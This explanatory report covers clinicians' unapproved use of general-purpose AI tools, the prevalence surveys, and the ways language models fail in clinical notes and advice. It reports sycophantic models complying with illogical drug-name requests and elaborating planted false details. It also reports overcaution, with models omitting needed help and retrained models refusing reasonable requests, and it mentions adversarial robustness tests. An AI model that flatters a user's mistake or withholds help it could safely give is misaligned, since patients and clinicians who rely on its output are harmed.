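# Governing general-purpose AI tools that clinicians adopt outside formal procurement

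## The tools, how they reach patient care and how common this is

In health care, many writers use the term "shadow AI" for work done with an artificial intelligence (AI) tool that the employer has not assessed and authorised. A family doctor might use an app on her own phone to record a consultation and write it up. A hospital doctor might paste blood results into ChatGPT and ask what could explain them. Most of these tools are built on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and produce fluent writing in reply to what the user types or says.

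Health systems already have procedures for deciding whether a new scanner or computer system is fit for use. These procedures are triggered by events such as a purchase or a manufacturer's claim, but a clinician can start using a chatbot in a web browser without triggering them. The technology also fails in an unfamiliar way. A model running exactly as its maker intended can still put an invented finding into a note, leave out an allergy or agree with a doctor's mistake. This is a behavioural failure, meaning a harmful output or action from a model that is running normally. It causes no error message or crash, so it goes undetected unless someone notices that the text is wrong.

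### The tools and the model underneath

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the note or letter from it. UK documents call it ambient voice technology, or AVT. A microphone, often the one in the doctor's phone, picks up the conversation, and speech recognition software turns the sound into a transcript. The scribe then sends the transcript to a language model with standing instructions, for example to follow the headings of a clinic letter and leave out small talk. The model writes a draft, which the doctor reads, corrects and saves in the patient's record. Mistakes can enter during transcription or drafting, and the finished note doesn't show which step introduced them.

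General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions, summarise documents and rewrite text for anyone who opens the website. They have no specific clinical purpose, but a doctor can use one for medical work by typing a medical request. If the doctor pastes in a transcript, the chatbot can do much of what a scribe does, though without the template or the link to the patient's record.

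Clinician-only answer tools combine features of a reference book and a chatbot. OpenEvidence, a popular American example, answers clinical questions asked in ordinary language by drawing on the medical literature, much of which the company licenses from publishers. Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine* describes agreements covering JAMA and, from 1990 onwards, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and its sister titles. Tools of this type commonly search a library for passages relevant to the question and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. Readers can check the cited passages, but the model can still misread a passage or leave out an important one.

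AI tools often carry a different brand name from the model they run on. A general-purpose model is a large language model built for many tasks rather than one stated medical use. A small number of companies train such models and rent access to other firms, which send requests over the internet and pay by volume. A start-up can therefore sell an AI scribe without training a language model. It writes the instructions, adds templates and speech recognition, limits what the user can ask for, and puts its own name on the product. Other vendors train or adapt their own models, and a doctor usually cannot tell from the screen which kind of product she is using.

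Because of this layering, two products that share a model can behave differently if their instructions differ, and a single fault in the model can surface in many products. Either the vendor or the company that supplies the model can replace the model or reword the instructions without any visible sign to the user. A tool that a doctor tried out in March may therefore behave differently in June under the same name.

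### The assurance routes and what sets each one going

An assurance route is an established procedure meant to show that a tool is safe or worthwhile, before or during use. Most routes that apply to these tools predate them.

Clinical governance is the system by which a health organisation answers for the quality and safety of its care, and it includes decisions about which software staff may use. Governance of a new tool normally starts when someone in the organisation asks to buy it, pilot it or connect it to patient records.

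Health technology assessment (HTA) is a structured evaluation of a technology's clinical effect, cost and wider consequences, used to inform decisions about funding or adopting it. It normally starts when a manufacturer submits a product to an assessment body, or when a ministry or national agency selects a topic.

Vigilance is the reporting and investigation of serious incidents involving medical devices already on the market. It starts when a clinician, patient or manufacturer recognises that a device may have contributed to serious harm and files a report.

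Medical device law applies earlier than vigilance and depends on a product's intended purpose, the use that the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions and promotion. Software sold for diagnosing disease has to meet the law's requirements before it goes on sale, but a general writing assistant may not have to, however doctors later use it. The final check is the clinician's own review of the output, which doesn't depend on an institution and in principle happens every time.

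When a doctor uses a chatbot to interpret blood results, she makes no purchase request, so her hospital's governance committee has nothing to review. The chatbot's maker has not submitted it for assessment either. If the answer is wrong and the patient is harmed, an incident report depends on someone linking the harm to a chatbot session she has since closed. Her own reading of the answer is the only check certain to have a chance of catching the error.

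### Four ways in

The simplest way for clinicians to use a general-purpose AI tool at work is through a personal account. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed what Swedish doctors wrote about using AI at work. The doctors mostly described using general tools, above all ChatGPT, through personal accounts and private devices. Several had programmed their own tools. A phone on a mobile network bypasses any blocks on the hospital's computers, and the hospital has no contract with the supplier and no log of what the doctor entered or what the tool produced. The output may reach the patient as a sentence in a letter or by influencing the doctor's thinking, and in both cases the medical record can look ordinary.

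Free trials differ in that the vendor approaches the clinician. The Royal College of General Practitioners (2025), in *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, reported that GPs (general practitioners, the UK's family doctors) often have to choose tools based on colleagues' experience or direct marketing from AI companies. A scribe is easy to sell this way because it can run on a phone with no connection to the record system, and the doctor copies the text across. Because the trial is free, no purchase request reaches anyone responsible for checking the tool. By the time the trial ends and someone requests a budget, the tool may already have written notes for hundreds of patients, and the reviewer has to decide whether to take away a tool that staff have come to like.

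Other tools are free and open to anyone with a professional licence. OpenEvidence asks new users for the identifying number that the US government issues to licensed providers. The core product is free because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The same article reports that OpenEvidence was used in nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. A licence check establishes who the user is but not whether their employer has reviewed the tool, and users can easily mistake a "professionals only" restriction for an endorsement. Some employers learn of the use late. Monument Health, an American provider, blocked OpenEvidence after discovering that one doctor had used it with information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool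 over patient data concerns* (2026).

An AI feature can also appear inside software that the organisation already owns. For example, an update to an electronic record system might add a button that summarises the chart or drafts a reply to a patient. The organisation assessed the record system, but perhaps years before the feature existed. Staff can reasonably assume that anything inside the official record has been approved, so this is the hardest of the four to recognise as unapproved use. Whether it is unapproved depends on whether anyone examined the feature before it went live. Such use could be common. *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a survey by Elation Health, an American supplier of record software, in which daily AI use among primary care clinicians rose from 45% in mid-2025 to 75% in late 2026. Yesil links the growth to automation inside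 the record. Elation sells such software and so has an interest in the finding, but it is plausible that clinicians most often use the tools that take the fewest clicks.

### How common it is

Most published figures count all AI use, regardless of who supplied the tool. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of respondents said they used AI in their work, double the share in 2023. The association surveyed 1,692 US doctors between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The 80% figure would include a surgeon who dictates into a scribe that her hospital bought and tested, as well as a psychiatrist who pastes session notes into a personal chatbot account. Only the psychiatrist's use is unapproved.

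The same holds for the survey that Doximity, an online network for US doctors with its own AI tools, published on 12 November 2026. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that more than half of the physicians said they used AI daily, and that they used it for clinical matters such as searching the literature as well as for paperwork. An earlier Doximity report, which Hughes (2026) covered in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*, had put the share using AI daily or weekly at more than 65%. These figures don't show whether use rose or fell, because the first counts only daily users and the second includes weekly ones. Doximity also reported in its November headline that few doctors have clear rules for AI in their practice. Where an employer has set no rule, nobody has authorised or refused the tool, so it is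 hard to say whether its use is approved.

The largest body of data comes from usage logs, which do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. A federally funded team led from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed 271 million queries that 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. The results were published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. Monthly users grew from 355 at the start of the study period to 703,265 at the end, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The team used a language model to sort the queries by purpose and found that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Queries about treatment and management were much more common than those about diagnosis (13.9%), and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty.

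As ICT&health pointed out, the researchers did not establish whether the answers were accurate, how often clinicians acted on them or whether patients did better. A query log also doesn't show whether an employer approved the use. Some hospitals have restricted such tools while others are building them into their record systems, so the 703,265 monthly users must include both people who have their employer's full consent and people whose employer doesn't know they use the tools.

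Merging "uses AI" with "uses unapproved AI" therefore inflates the problem wherever hospitals supply most of the tools. It can also hide the problem, because heavy use of a hospital's approved scribe doesn't show how much the same staff use chatbots on their phones. Insurance Journal (2025) made this mistake in an article on unapproved AI in Canadian health care. It cited, as evidence of the spread of unapproved AI, a finding that about one in five UK GPs used generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) for letters or notes. That finding covered use with or without an employer's permission. The article had anecdotal reports from Canada itself and acknowledged that national data are limited.

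CITE Research surveyed 518 people in US hospitals and health systems online in December 2025 for Wolters Kluwer Health, a medical information company. Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced that 40% had encountered an unauthorised AI tool at work and "nearly 20 percent" had used one. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* gives the exact figure for use as 17%, with rates of 15% among doctors and 19% among administrators. The 57% in the headline is the sum of 40% and 17%, which makes sense only if respondents had to pick a single answer, since anyone who has used a tool has also encountered it.

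One in ten reported using an unauthorised tool for direct patient care, but it is unclear which group this figure covers. The sample had 256 providers and 262 administrators. A tenth of the whole sample would be about 52 people, well over half of the roughly 88 who admitted any unauthorised use, which would be surprising given that about half the sample were administrators. Wolters Kluwer's release gives the figure straight after a remark about providers, and a tenth of the providers would be only about 26 people.

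The 17% figure could be too high or too low. Wolters Kluwer, which sponsored the survey, sells an alternative, and its web report on the survey, *Operating in the dark*, includes a statement from the division's chief executive that clinicians should use only "purpose-built" AI systems. A high figure supports that argument. But respondents had to admit to something their employer had not allowed, which people tend to under-report. Many may also have been guessing about what was allowed, since the company reports that only 29% of providers and 17% of administrators were aware of the main AI policies where they worked. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of one person in six, from a small sample.

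The best UK evidence comes from questions that the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, added to an annual survey by the Royal College of General Practitioners. The Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reports that 28% of 2,108 practising GPs used AI tools in their clinical practice. Of all the GPs surveyed, 13% used only tools that their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both. So 15% of GPs, slightly more than half of the AI users, used at least one tool they had obtained themselves. Optum UK, a health technology company, helped pay for the focus groups that accompanied the survey.

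The Royal College of General Practitioners' *GP Voice Survey* (2025) ran from 28 July to 20 August 2025 and had a response rate of 4.95%. With 2,108 responses, the ordinary sampling error on the 15% figure is about 1.5 percentage points either way. The larger doubt is whether the members who replied resemble those who didn't. The questionnaire's broad scope eases this concern slightly. It covered the whole job, from premises to pay and workload, so an interest in AI was not the obvious reason to respond.

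"Obtained independently" is also only a proxy for "unapproved". Partners own and run most UK general practices, and 27% of the survey's respondents were partners. When a partner picks a scribe for herself, the user and the employer are to some extent the same person. A tool that the practice provides may also not have been properly assessed, because practices take their lead from integrated care boards, the local NHS bodies, and focus group participants reported that some boards forbid all AI use while others encourage supervised trials. The pattern by age does fit informal adoption, since 15% of GPs under 35 used only tools they had obtained themselves, compared with 8% of those aged 55 or over.

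*General practitioners adoption of generative artificial intelligence* reports an earlier survey, from January 2025, of a convenience sample of British GPs registered with Doctors.net.uk, a marketing platform for clinicians. A quarter used generative AI in clinical work, up from a fifth the year before, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025). Of the 249 users, 95% had no professional training in the tools. Asked about the previous twelve months, 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use such tools and only 3% said their employer had prohibited it, so at least 82% had neither encouragement nor a ban. Much of the so-called shadow AI in British general practice therefore seems to occur where employers have set no rule against it.

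In the rest of Europe, the evidence comes from interviews. *Safe AI For Patients*, by Simon and Day, described the launch of a project by Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, and the researcher Júlia Keserű. The plan was to interview people and send freedom of information requests to hospitals and regulators. Partner groups in nine EU countries helped, and the AI Collaborative, a non-profit funder, provided money. Keserű published the results on 24 November 2026 after interviews with more than 50 hospital staff, academics and patient advocates. According to *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) that drew on a story in EUobserver, clinicians in public hospitals were using ChatGPT and Gemini for help with diagnosis or notes, and were entering patient details without removing identifying information. Interviews on this scale can show that a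 practice exists and how people explain it, but not what percentage of clinicians do it.

The American 17% and the British 15% can't be compared directly because they come from different questions put to different groups of staff. Both figures date from 2025, and AI use among doctors has grown since. None of these surveys shows whether unapproved use has grown too, or has shrunk in places where hospitals have since bought approved tools.

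### Why clinicians do it

The most common reason for using these tools is to save time. Half of Wolters Kluwer's respondents cited a need for faster workflows. The British focus groups also named saved time as the main benefit, and the GPs in them mostly used it to rest and cut overtime rather than to offer extra appointments. In a comment published by the Royal College of General Practitioners, one senior GP estimated that a scribe saved a good 60 minutes of administration a day. The same GP also described relief from the cognitive burden, a benefit that measures of time saved don't capture.

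Doctors' own accounts are scarcer, and the fullest source is a Swedish study by Petersson and colleagues. Its online survey, run between December 2023 and January 2024, was sent to 557 doctors and completed by 357. Only doctors who already used AI at work could take part, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the practice was, and the chatbots of that period were much weaker than today's. The doctors' motives have probably changed less than the technology. The researchers asked open questions, such as how AI had changed the doctors' work and what had influenced the decision to use it. They had not planned to study unapproved use, but the doctors freely described tools that nobody had procured or certified for medical use, so the researchers restarted the analysis to focus on this.

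Many of the doctors used ChatGPT to think through cases and get a second opinion, as they might with a colleague, when symptoms were hard to interpret or a condition was rare. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, with identifying details removed, and received a list of possible diagnoses. Another used it in English because it worked better than in Swedish. Others had trouble explaining things to patients, and one used it to turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could follow. Some used it to keep up with research in their field. Others were curious and wanted to find out how good the technology was before it was officially introduced.

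Petersson and colleagues conclude that doctors use these tools mainly to make up for the lack of approved ones. The answers fit that conclusion, but it is the researchers' interpretation, because no question asked the doctors why they had gone around their employer. When the doctors described the administrative help they wanted, none said whether the tool should have formal approval. A hospital that buys an approved chatbot may therefore meet the need for one without ending the use of unapproved tools, particularly among doctors who are curious about them. The researchers' explanation of why unapproved use persists is more persuasive. The doctor benefits at once, from a finished letter or a useful suggestion, while much of the risk, such as legal exposure or a security breach, comes later and falls on the organisation.

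Keserű's interviews add a cause from outside the hospital. Managers told her team that EU rules on data, AI and health overlap and sometimes contradict one another, making full compliance extremely difficult, and European start-ups struggle to get suitable products into public hospitals. Staff under pressure then use the AI tools on their phones. Liberties campaigns on data protection, so it is a somewhat unexpected source for a complaint about too many rules. Keserű also warned that simplifying the rules must not weaken patients' rights.

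Most of these clinicians seem aware of the risks. In the Nuffield Trust figures, 80% of GPs who used self-obtained tools were concerned about professional liability and 70% about clinical errors. The shares were modestly higher among non-users, at 89% and 83%. Most of the GPs using these tools did so despite already having the concerns that a warning from their employer would raise.

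## How general-purpose models fail in clinical work

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment of text, based on its instructions and the text it has already received. Its developer also trains it further to produce replies that human raters prefer. Neither process checks the model's statements against the patient. The model generates an invented blood pressure the same way it generates a correct one, in equally confident prose, so a doctor can't tell them apart by how they read.

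*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study AI summaries of medical text, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published rates of invented content, so no single error rate sums up the result. It also cites a review of 30 studies of such summaries, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. The evidence on generated notes is also dated. The most detailed study used a model from June 2023, and most tests of newer models concern medical advice, not notes.

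### Invented content

An invention, which researchers usually call a hallucination, is a statement in the output that nothing in the input supports. Clinical notes follow familiar patterns, which the model has learned. Notes about a cough usually include chest findings, so the model is likely to write "chest clear" even if the doctor never listened to the chest. A template with a heading for examination findings makes this even more likely.

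In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the largest manual check of generated notes. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which develops a tool for generating such notes. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 draft notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations under varying instructions. The study had 18 set-ups of 25 notes each, including one in which clinicians wrote the notes for comparison. Fifty doctors marked the notes, two to each note, by comparing every sentence with the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

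Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained invented information. The team rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. These major errors were most common in the plan, the part of the note that sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the set-up. In one set-up, the model first broke the transcript into a list of short facts and then wrote the note from the list. The 25 notes contained 54 inventions, more than a quarter of all those in the study, even though the extra step might seem like a safeguard. A simpler structured prompt had led to nine, and a set-up with a fixed format and a long list of style rules led to three. A buyer therefore learns little about a product's accuracy from the name of its underlying model.

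Human-written notes contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per note. In their own comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more invented statements than the model's but fewer omissions.

These figures are for a 2023 model working from finished transcripts, so they exclude speech recognition errors. Newer models may well do better, but nobody seems to have published a count on this scale for a 2026 model.

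### What a 1% error rate means for a whole note

Suppose that 1% of sentences contain an invention and that errors are independent. The chance that a 30-sentence note contains no inventions is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so the chance that it contains at least one is about 26%. Thirty sentences is a realistic length, since the notes in Asgari's study averaged 29. A doctor who signs 20 such notes a day would sign about five with something invented in them, unless she caught it first.

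Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the transcript garbles the name of a drug, the mistake can spread to the history, the medication list and the plan. A rambling consultation about three problems also gives the model more chances to go wrong than a repeat prescription does. The average rate still implies 30 inventions in every 100 notes, but if they come in threes, they affect only 10 notes, rather than the 26 expected if errors were independent, and each affected note is worse. A doctor who finds one invention therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of that note. Long runs of clean notes may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it.

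Error rates also differ by product. The worst set-up in Asgari's study averaged more than two fabrications per note and the best had about one in every eight notes, so an average of the two would mislead users of either.

Most of these errors are minor. In the same study, 56% of inventions and 83% of omissions would not have changed the diagnosis or treatment, because much of a note is background that nobody acts on. If a patient says he has been tired and the note records that he has been sleeping badly, the treatment for his ingrown toenail stays the same. In the example above, if 44% of inventions are major, the rate of major inventions is 0.44% per sentence, and the chance of at least one in a 30-sentence note falls to about 12%.

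That is still one note in eight, and it shows why the rate of fabrications alone is a poor guide to danger. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) make this case for orthodontics in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They asked five models 100 questions, including 45 that named something that doesn't exist, and both counted the errors and sorted them by severity. They argue that a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol count equally in a simple rate, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things.

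### Omissions

Any summary of a consultation leaves things out, and a model may leave out details that matter. For example, a patient might mention in passing that penicillin once gave her a rash. The remark takes five seconds of a ten-minute consultation, and if the model omits it, the summary won't mention the allergy. A doctor can see an invented detail on the page, but can spot an omission only by remembering what the patient said.

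Asgari and colleagues found that the notes left out 1,712 clinically relevant sentences, or 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. They rated 286 of these omissions as major. The notes contained over three times as many major omissions as major inventions because omissions were much more common, although the team stresses that each invention was more likely to be major (44%, against 17% for omissions). Just over half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and about a third concerned past illnesses, medicines, allergies, or family and social history.

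Over four rounds, the team revised one type of prompt, adding style rules and fixing the headings. Major omissions in 25 notes fell from 61 to none, and minor ones fell from 130 to 54. The team used the same consultations in each round, so part of the gain may reflect a prompt that fits those cases unusually well.

Omissions matter at least as much when clinicians ask for advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a test built from 1,100 tasks in which a primary care clinician consults a specialist. Experts in 10 specialties rated the potential harm or benefit of 4,249 possible management decisions, averaging three ratings per decision. The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up sources before answering. Following the recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, the rate for the worst performer. More than 80% of the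 severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test.

Measured failure rates depend on the test's method. In a smaller test described in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper that proposes using AI models to grade medical answers for harm, Draelos and colleagues found unsafe replies to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions, depending on which of four older models answered. Answering patients' questions is a different task from specialist consultation, and graders who look for unsafe statements may pass an answer that is merely incomplete.

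*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered study of six models, scored each reply separately for harm from what it stated and harm from what it left out, with zero meaning no harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for what it stated and 1.13 for what it left out. Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 0.16 and 0.79. These two models would have ranked as the safest of the six if the test had counted only false or dangerous statements. Training a model to avoid dangerous statements may push it towards harmful omissions, since the surest way to avoid a wrong sentence is to write fewer sentences. A clinician who asks about stopping a sedative and is told only to consult a specialist has received no false information, but the patient may still need a tapering schedule that evening.

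### Reversed meaning and wrong attribution

A model can drop or add the "no" in "no chest pain" and still produce a fluent sentence. In Asgari's study, 56 of the 191 inventions (about 30%) were of this kind, where the note contradicted something clinically relevant in the consultation. They appeared mostly in the plan. For example, a GP might tell a patient to keep taking his blood thinner before a minor procedure, while the note records that he should stop. The team considered these the most worrying inventions because a colleague who reads the note later can't know which version is true.

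Wrong attribution occurs when the model attaches a true fact to the wrong person, body part or time. For example, a patient mentions her mother's breast cancer, and the note lists breast cancer in the patient's own history. Asgari and colleagues classed a further 33 inventions (17%) as contextual, meaning that the model had mixed unrelated topics. This category partly overlaps with wrong attribution.

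*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on reports of stroke operations to remove clots from arteries in the brain. Four of the models invented content at rates between 23% and 25%. Of the inventions, 45% gave the wrong side of the body and 31% named the wrong reopened vessel. One summary described a successful operation as unsuccessful. According to the researchers, these reports repeat "left", "right" and the names of vessels so often that the models combine them incorrectly. Models this small are much weaker than those behind commercial chatbots, so the rates don't apply to those products. But the same type of mistake could plausibly occur in any document that repeats similar terms, such as a letter about both knees.

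The obvious risk with ambient scribes is that they attribute one speaker's words to another, especially when a parent or interpreter does much of the talking. No one seems to have published a count of how often this happens.

### Output beyond the task

An AI scribe is supposed to record what the doctor and patient said. But the notes that models learn from also contain diagnoses and explanations, and a model may supply these even when the doctor didn't. Suppose a patient who takes amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, mentions swollen ankles, and the doctor decides to examine them next week. The draft reads "ankle swelling secondary to amlodipine". The addition is hard to notice because swelling is a recognised side effect of the drug and the explanation may be correct. A colleague who opens the record later will take it for the doctor's conclusion and may not look for heart failure.

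The closest measurement of how often a scribe adds a diagnosis, test or treatment is again in Asgari's study, where 20 of the 191 inventions (10%) were guesses about the cause of a condition. The study grouped other additions with fabrications, so it doesn't show the full rate. One of the team's prompts told the model not to link conditions to causes unless the physician had done so. Such an instruction helps only if the model follows it, and a doctor who pastes a transcript into a general chatbot doesn't have one unless she writes it herself.

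### Agreement with the user's mistake

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy. It stems partly from the training that makes chatbots pleasant to use, in which human raters tend to prefer replies that do what the user asked over replies that challenge the request. For example, a doctor might ask for a letter explaining that her patient is switching from a branded drug to a safer one, when the second drug is the generic version of the same medicine. Writing the letter would look helpful, but it would repeat the doctor's mistake.

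In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would comply with requests that treated a drug's brand and generic names as different drugs, such as asking why acetaminophen (paracetamol) is safer than Tylenol, an American brand of it. They chose drug names because the correct answer is beyond dispute, and because their earlier work had shown that the models could match the names nearly perfectly. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, complied for all 50 drug pairs. Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, complied for 47. The larger Llama3-70B did best but still refused only 21 times. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded the replies, and people checked its grading.

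The models had the knowledge to object but failed to use it properly. When the prompt said they could reject the request and told them to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 47 of 50 cases. The smaller Llama also refused more often, though frequently without a correct explanation. A clinician who receives a refusal without an explanation may rephrase the question.

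Chen and colleagues also retrained two models on 300 examples of illogical requests. GPT-4o-mini then rejected all 100 false requests about cancer drugs, up from 12, and Llama3-8B rejected 99, up from 30. The team concluded that the models remained useful, because their scores on general tests hardly changed. But of 20 reasonable requests, the retrained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. Twenty requests are too few for a firm estimate, but refusals at that rate would irritate clinicians, who could switch to other chatbots on their phones.

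A team at Mount Sinai in New York tested a different kind of false premise by writing 300 short patient cases, each containing one made-up detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a "cardiac spiral sign". Physicians validated the cases. Six models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. Respan, a software vendor, puts the average at 65.9% and reports that a one-line warning in the prompt cut it to 44.2%. In *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Mount Sinai argues for tools that can spot dubious input and respond with caution, not for abandoning AI in medicine.

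Doctors don't invent blood tests, as the Mount Sinai researchers did. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of studies that try to cause medical models to make mistakes, classes the Mount Sinai test as unlike real-world use because the researchers misrepresented the facts on purpose. The 50% to 82% range should therefore not be read as an error rate for ordinary questions. But false details can also reach models by accident. Speech recognition can turn a drug's name into a word that doesn't exist, and a doctor can paste in a result from the wrong patient's record. The model's tendency to build on false details matters just as much in these cases as in the experiment.

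All these models are now old. Respan, a vendor, reports that the Mount Sinai group repeated the test on GPT-5, released in 2025, which accepted the planted detail in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Respan's summary is weak support for the exact figures, but it is a reason not to assume that each new model will be harder to mislead. The drug-name results are best read as a record of older models, and as a demonstration that a model can encode a fact and still produce text inconsistent with it.

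The remedy in both experiments was a sentence or two of extra instruction. In an AI scribe or a hospital chatbot, the vendor or the hospital can add that instruction once for everyone. A clinician using a personal account has to think of it herself, and she needs it most when she doesn't know she has made a mistake.

### Failure to say that information is missing

A general-purpose model can suggest a plausible insulin dose without knowing the patient's correction factor, the amount by which one unit lowers that patient's blood sugar. An experienced colleague would ask for it first. Most questions in the model's training text come with answers, and a reply that assumes typical values reads better than one that asks for more information. The clinician may then mistake a dose for an average patient for one specific to her patient.

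*IatroBench* included six scenarios where caution was the right response, among them an insulin request and a request to identify a pill that could be counterfeit fentanyl. Averaged over the six models, harm from what the replies stated was 0.45, well within the limit the researchers had set in advance. Harm from what the replies left out was 1.15, slightly above their target of 1. So the models mostly avoided rash answers when they lacked key facts, but some of their caution meant giving less help. Six scenarios are too few to show how the models would behave across the range of incomplete questions clinicians ask.

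With AI scribes, the problem arises when a note has a heading for something nobody discussed. If smoking never came up, the note should say so or leave smoking out, not record "non-smoker". Asgari and colleagues told the model to write "not mentioned" for anything missing from the transcript. A later version of the prompt let it mark the status of a medical problem as unknown and asked for all important negative findings. Major inventions in 25 notes fell from four to one, and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. The new prompt differed in several other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the "unknown" option alone.

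That later prompt also told the model to omit any section for which the transcript had no information. This keeps notes short, but a reader who finds no family history in the note can't tell whether the doctor never asked about it or the scribe missed the answer.

### Answers that change with the wording

A model's reply depends on the exact text it receives, including parts that should make no difference. "Can I give this patient ibuprofen?" and "Is there any reason not to give this patient ibuprofen?" concern the same decision, but the second wording encourages the model to list risks. Many chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

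Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested whether GPT-5 would change its decisions when only a patient's social or demographic label changed. They presented 500 physician-validated emergency cases once without a label and once with each of 32 labels, for a total of 16,500 versions. The model answered the same four questions about each version, including how urgently the patient needed care. GPT-5's decisions varied with the labels at least as much as GPT-4o's had, and on several measures the newer model seemed worse. Some of these labels can be medically relevant, so even a perfectly fair model might not answer every version identically, but that doesn't as easily explain the lack of improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

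Tests designed to find weak points produce higher failure rates. *No-Harm-Jury* cites work by Pan and colleagues in which 94% of previously correct answers failed "dynamic robustness tests", which alter a question after the model has answered it correctly. A tester who keeps altering a question will usually find a change that breaks the answer, so a doctor who rephrases her question once faces a much smaller risk than the 94% suggests. Still, a clinician who gets good answers from a chatbot on three cases she knows well has tested only three particular wordings, which is weak evidence about how it will answer her next question.

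### Changed behaviour after a silent update

Silent updates, which are unannounced changes to a model or its instructions, can mislead users who are used to how a tool writes. Suppose an AI scribe has always written "allergies not discussed" when the subject didn't come up, but the line disappears after the vendor shortens the instructions to produce tidier notes. Doctors who relied on that line as a reminder to ask may now take its absence to mean the patient has no allergies.

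No study appears to have tested a live clinical product before and after such a change, but there is good indirect evidence that it could matter. In Asgari's study, changing only the model's instructions raised the number of invented statements in 25 notes from nine to 54. The team caught the problem because it was counting errors after each change, and it dropped the new instructions.

Replacing the model can also make a product worse. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* describes a comparison of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4V on medical images. The newer model was slightly better at identifying disease on X-rays (67.9% against 66.7%) but worse on CT scans (30.1% against 36.4%). The share of examinations with at least one invented finding rose from 46.8% to 60%, and the omission rate rose from 16.2% to 22.2%. A hospital that had tested the older version on X-rays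 and CT scans would have needed to repeat both tests, because performance improved on one and declined on the other.

Users often can't find out which version they are using. When researchers tested OpenEvidence in June 2026, they could record only the date, because the product had no version number. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies of the tool published between 2024 and 2026, lists the tool's continuous updating among the main limits of that research. The product may have changed between studies, so a difference between two results could come from the questions, the graders or the software.

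### General models against specialised clinical tools

The evidence is divided on whether tools built for medicine make fewer of these errors than general chatbots, though many clinicians would expect them to. Much of that evidence involves commercial interests.

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York health system, compared two specialised clinical tools with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The specialised tools were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant based on a long-established medical reference work. The researchers first used 500 questions from two public tests, MedQA and HealthBench, with three AI models as judges. After peer reviewers raised concerns about these tests, they added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group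 of twelve rated each answer to these questions for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which product had written it. The general models outperformed the specialised tools on all three sets of questions. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* gives an independent account of the study and the row that followed. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* presented the result as a challenge to the case for buying specialised tools at all.

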